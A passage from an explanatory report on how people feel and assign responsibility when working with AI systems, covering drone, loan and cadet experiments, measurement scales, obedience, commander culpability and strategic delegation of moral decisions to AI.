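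The two studies also measured responsibility differently, which could make the same opinions look different. Suppose an overseer rates their own responsibility at 6 and the AI's at 4 when they have several options, but at 3 and 2 when they have only one. On separate scales, like those in the drone experiment, the overseer's own rating halves. On a slider that divides responsibility between the two, the overseer's share is 60% both times. Because a slider only shows how people divide responsibility, and not whether they think anyone is very responsible, researchers need separate scales to detect a responsibility gap.

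### Feeling responsible and being responsible

People's ratings and slider responses don't establish who is actually responsible. In several of these experiments, their answers clearly differ from what an assessment of control and knowledge would suggest.

| Situation | What people felt or assigned | Who was in fact responsible |
|---|---|---|
| The drone's final crash, with two or more actions | Participants felt more responsible | Not the participants, since every action led to a crash |
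| The drone's final crash, with one action | Participants felt less responsible | Not the participants, for the same reason |
| A loan team's error | People gave the human more responsibility when the partner was an AI | Unknown, because the scenario does not say who did what |
| A cadet's decision to attack, with a recommendation | Cadets felt less responsible than with a basic aid | The cadet, who knew the risks and made the decision |

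The cadets met the conditions for responsibility about equally well in every block. With the risk scale, they could see the danger to their allies more easily than with the basic aid, so they arguably met the knowledge condition better, but they felt less responsible.

Orders can have a similar effect. Neuroscience News' *Obeying Orders Lowers Moral Responsibility Perception in the Brain* describes an experiment in which 19 officer cadets and 24 civilians gave a victim mild electric shocks, either by choice or on command. Their sense of agency, measured by intentional binding, was lower when they followed orders. If someone had no reasonable way to refuse an order, that pressure may partly excuse them, but their weaker sense of agency doesn't excuse them any further.

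People can be responsible for an agent's actions even if they were not involved when it acted. In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) argues that commanders who authorise a system with unpredictable effects remain culpable for the harm it does, even if they feel that the machine made the decision, because they disregarded their duty to minimise harm. For the same reason, Filler thinks that a simpler, more predictable system may be ethically preferable to a more advanced one that nobody understands. In *Tempted to cheat?*, an interview published by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Nils Köbis similarly counts users among those responsible for a machine's unethical behaviour, especially if they knowingly or subtly encouraged it.

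Being held responsible can have serious consequences, even when the judgment is mistaken. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) notes that legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense. If judges and juries share the intuitions of the people in the loan studies, an employee might get more of the blame simply because their partner was an AI. Nyilasy and colleagues recommend that organisations record who could make or override each decision, so that responsibility matches control more closely.

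Felt responsibility still matters because it can affect what people do next. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* distinguishes being held accountable for an outcome from a *sense* of responsibility, which involves thinking ahead about the purpose and consequences of one's actions. In most of the experiments, people rated how responsible they felt only after they had decided or the harm had happened. A supervisor who did not watch a drone carefully might still feel very guilty after it crashed, so these ratings cannot show whether an arrangement keeps people attentive.

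*Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* reports an experiment in which people could involve an AI in dividing money with another person. Those who did gave the other person significantly less. People were more likely to involve the AI if they thought it bore more responsibility or if they had a stronger concern for others, presumably because choosing to keep the money themselves would have troubled them more in the second case. For the same reason, an officer who would find it especially hard to abandon a victim might be more tempted to let the robot decide.
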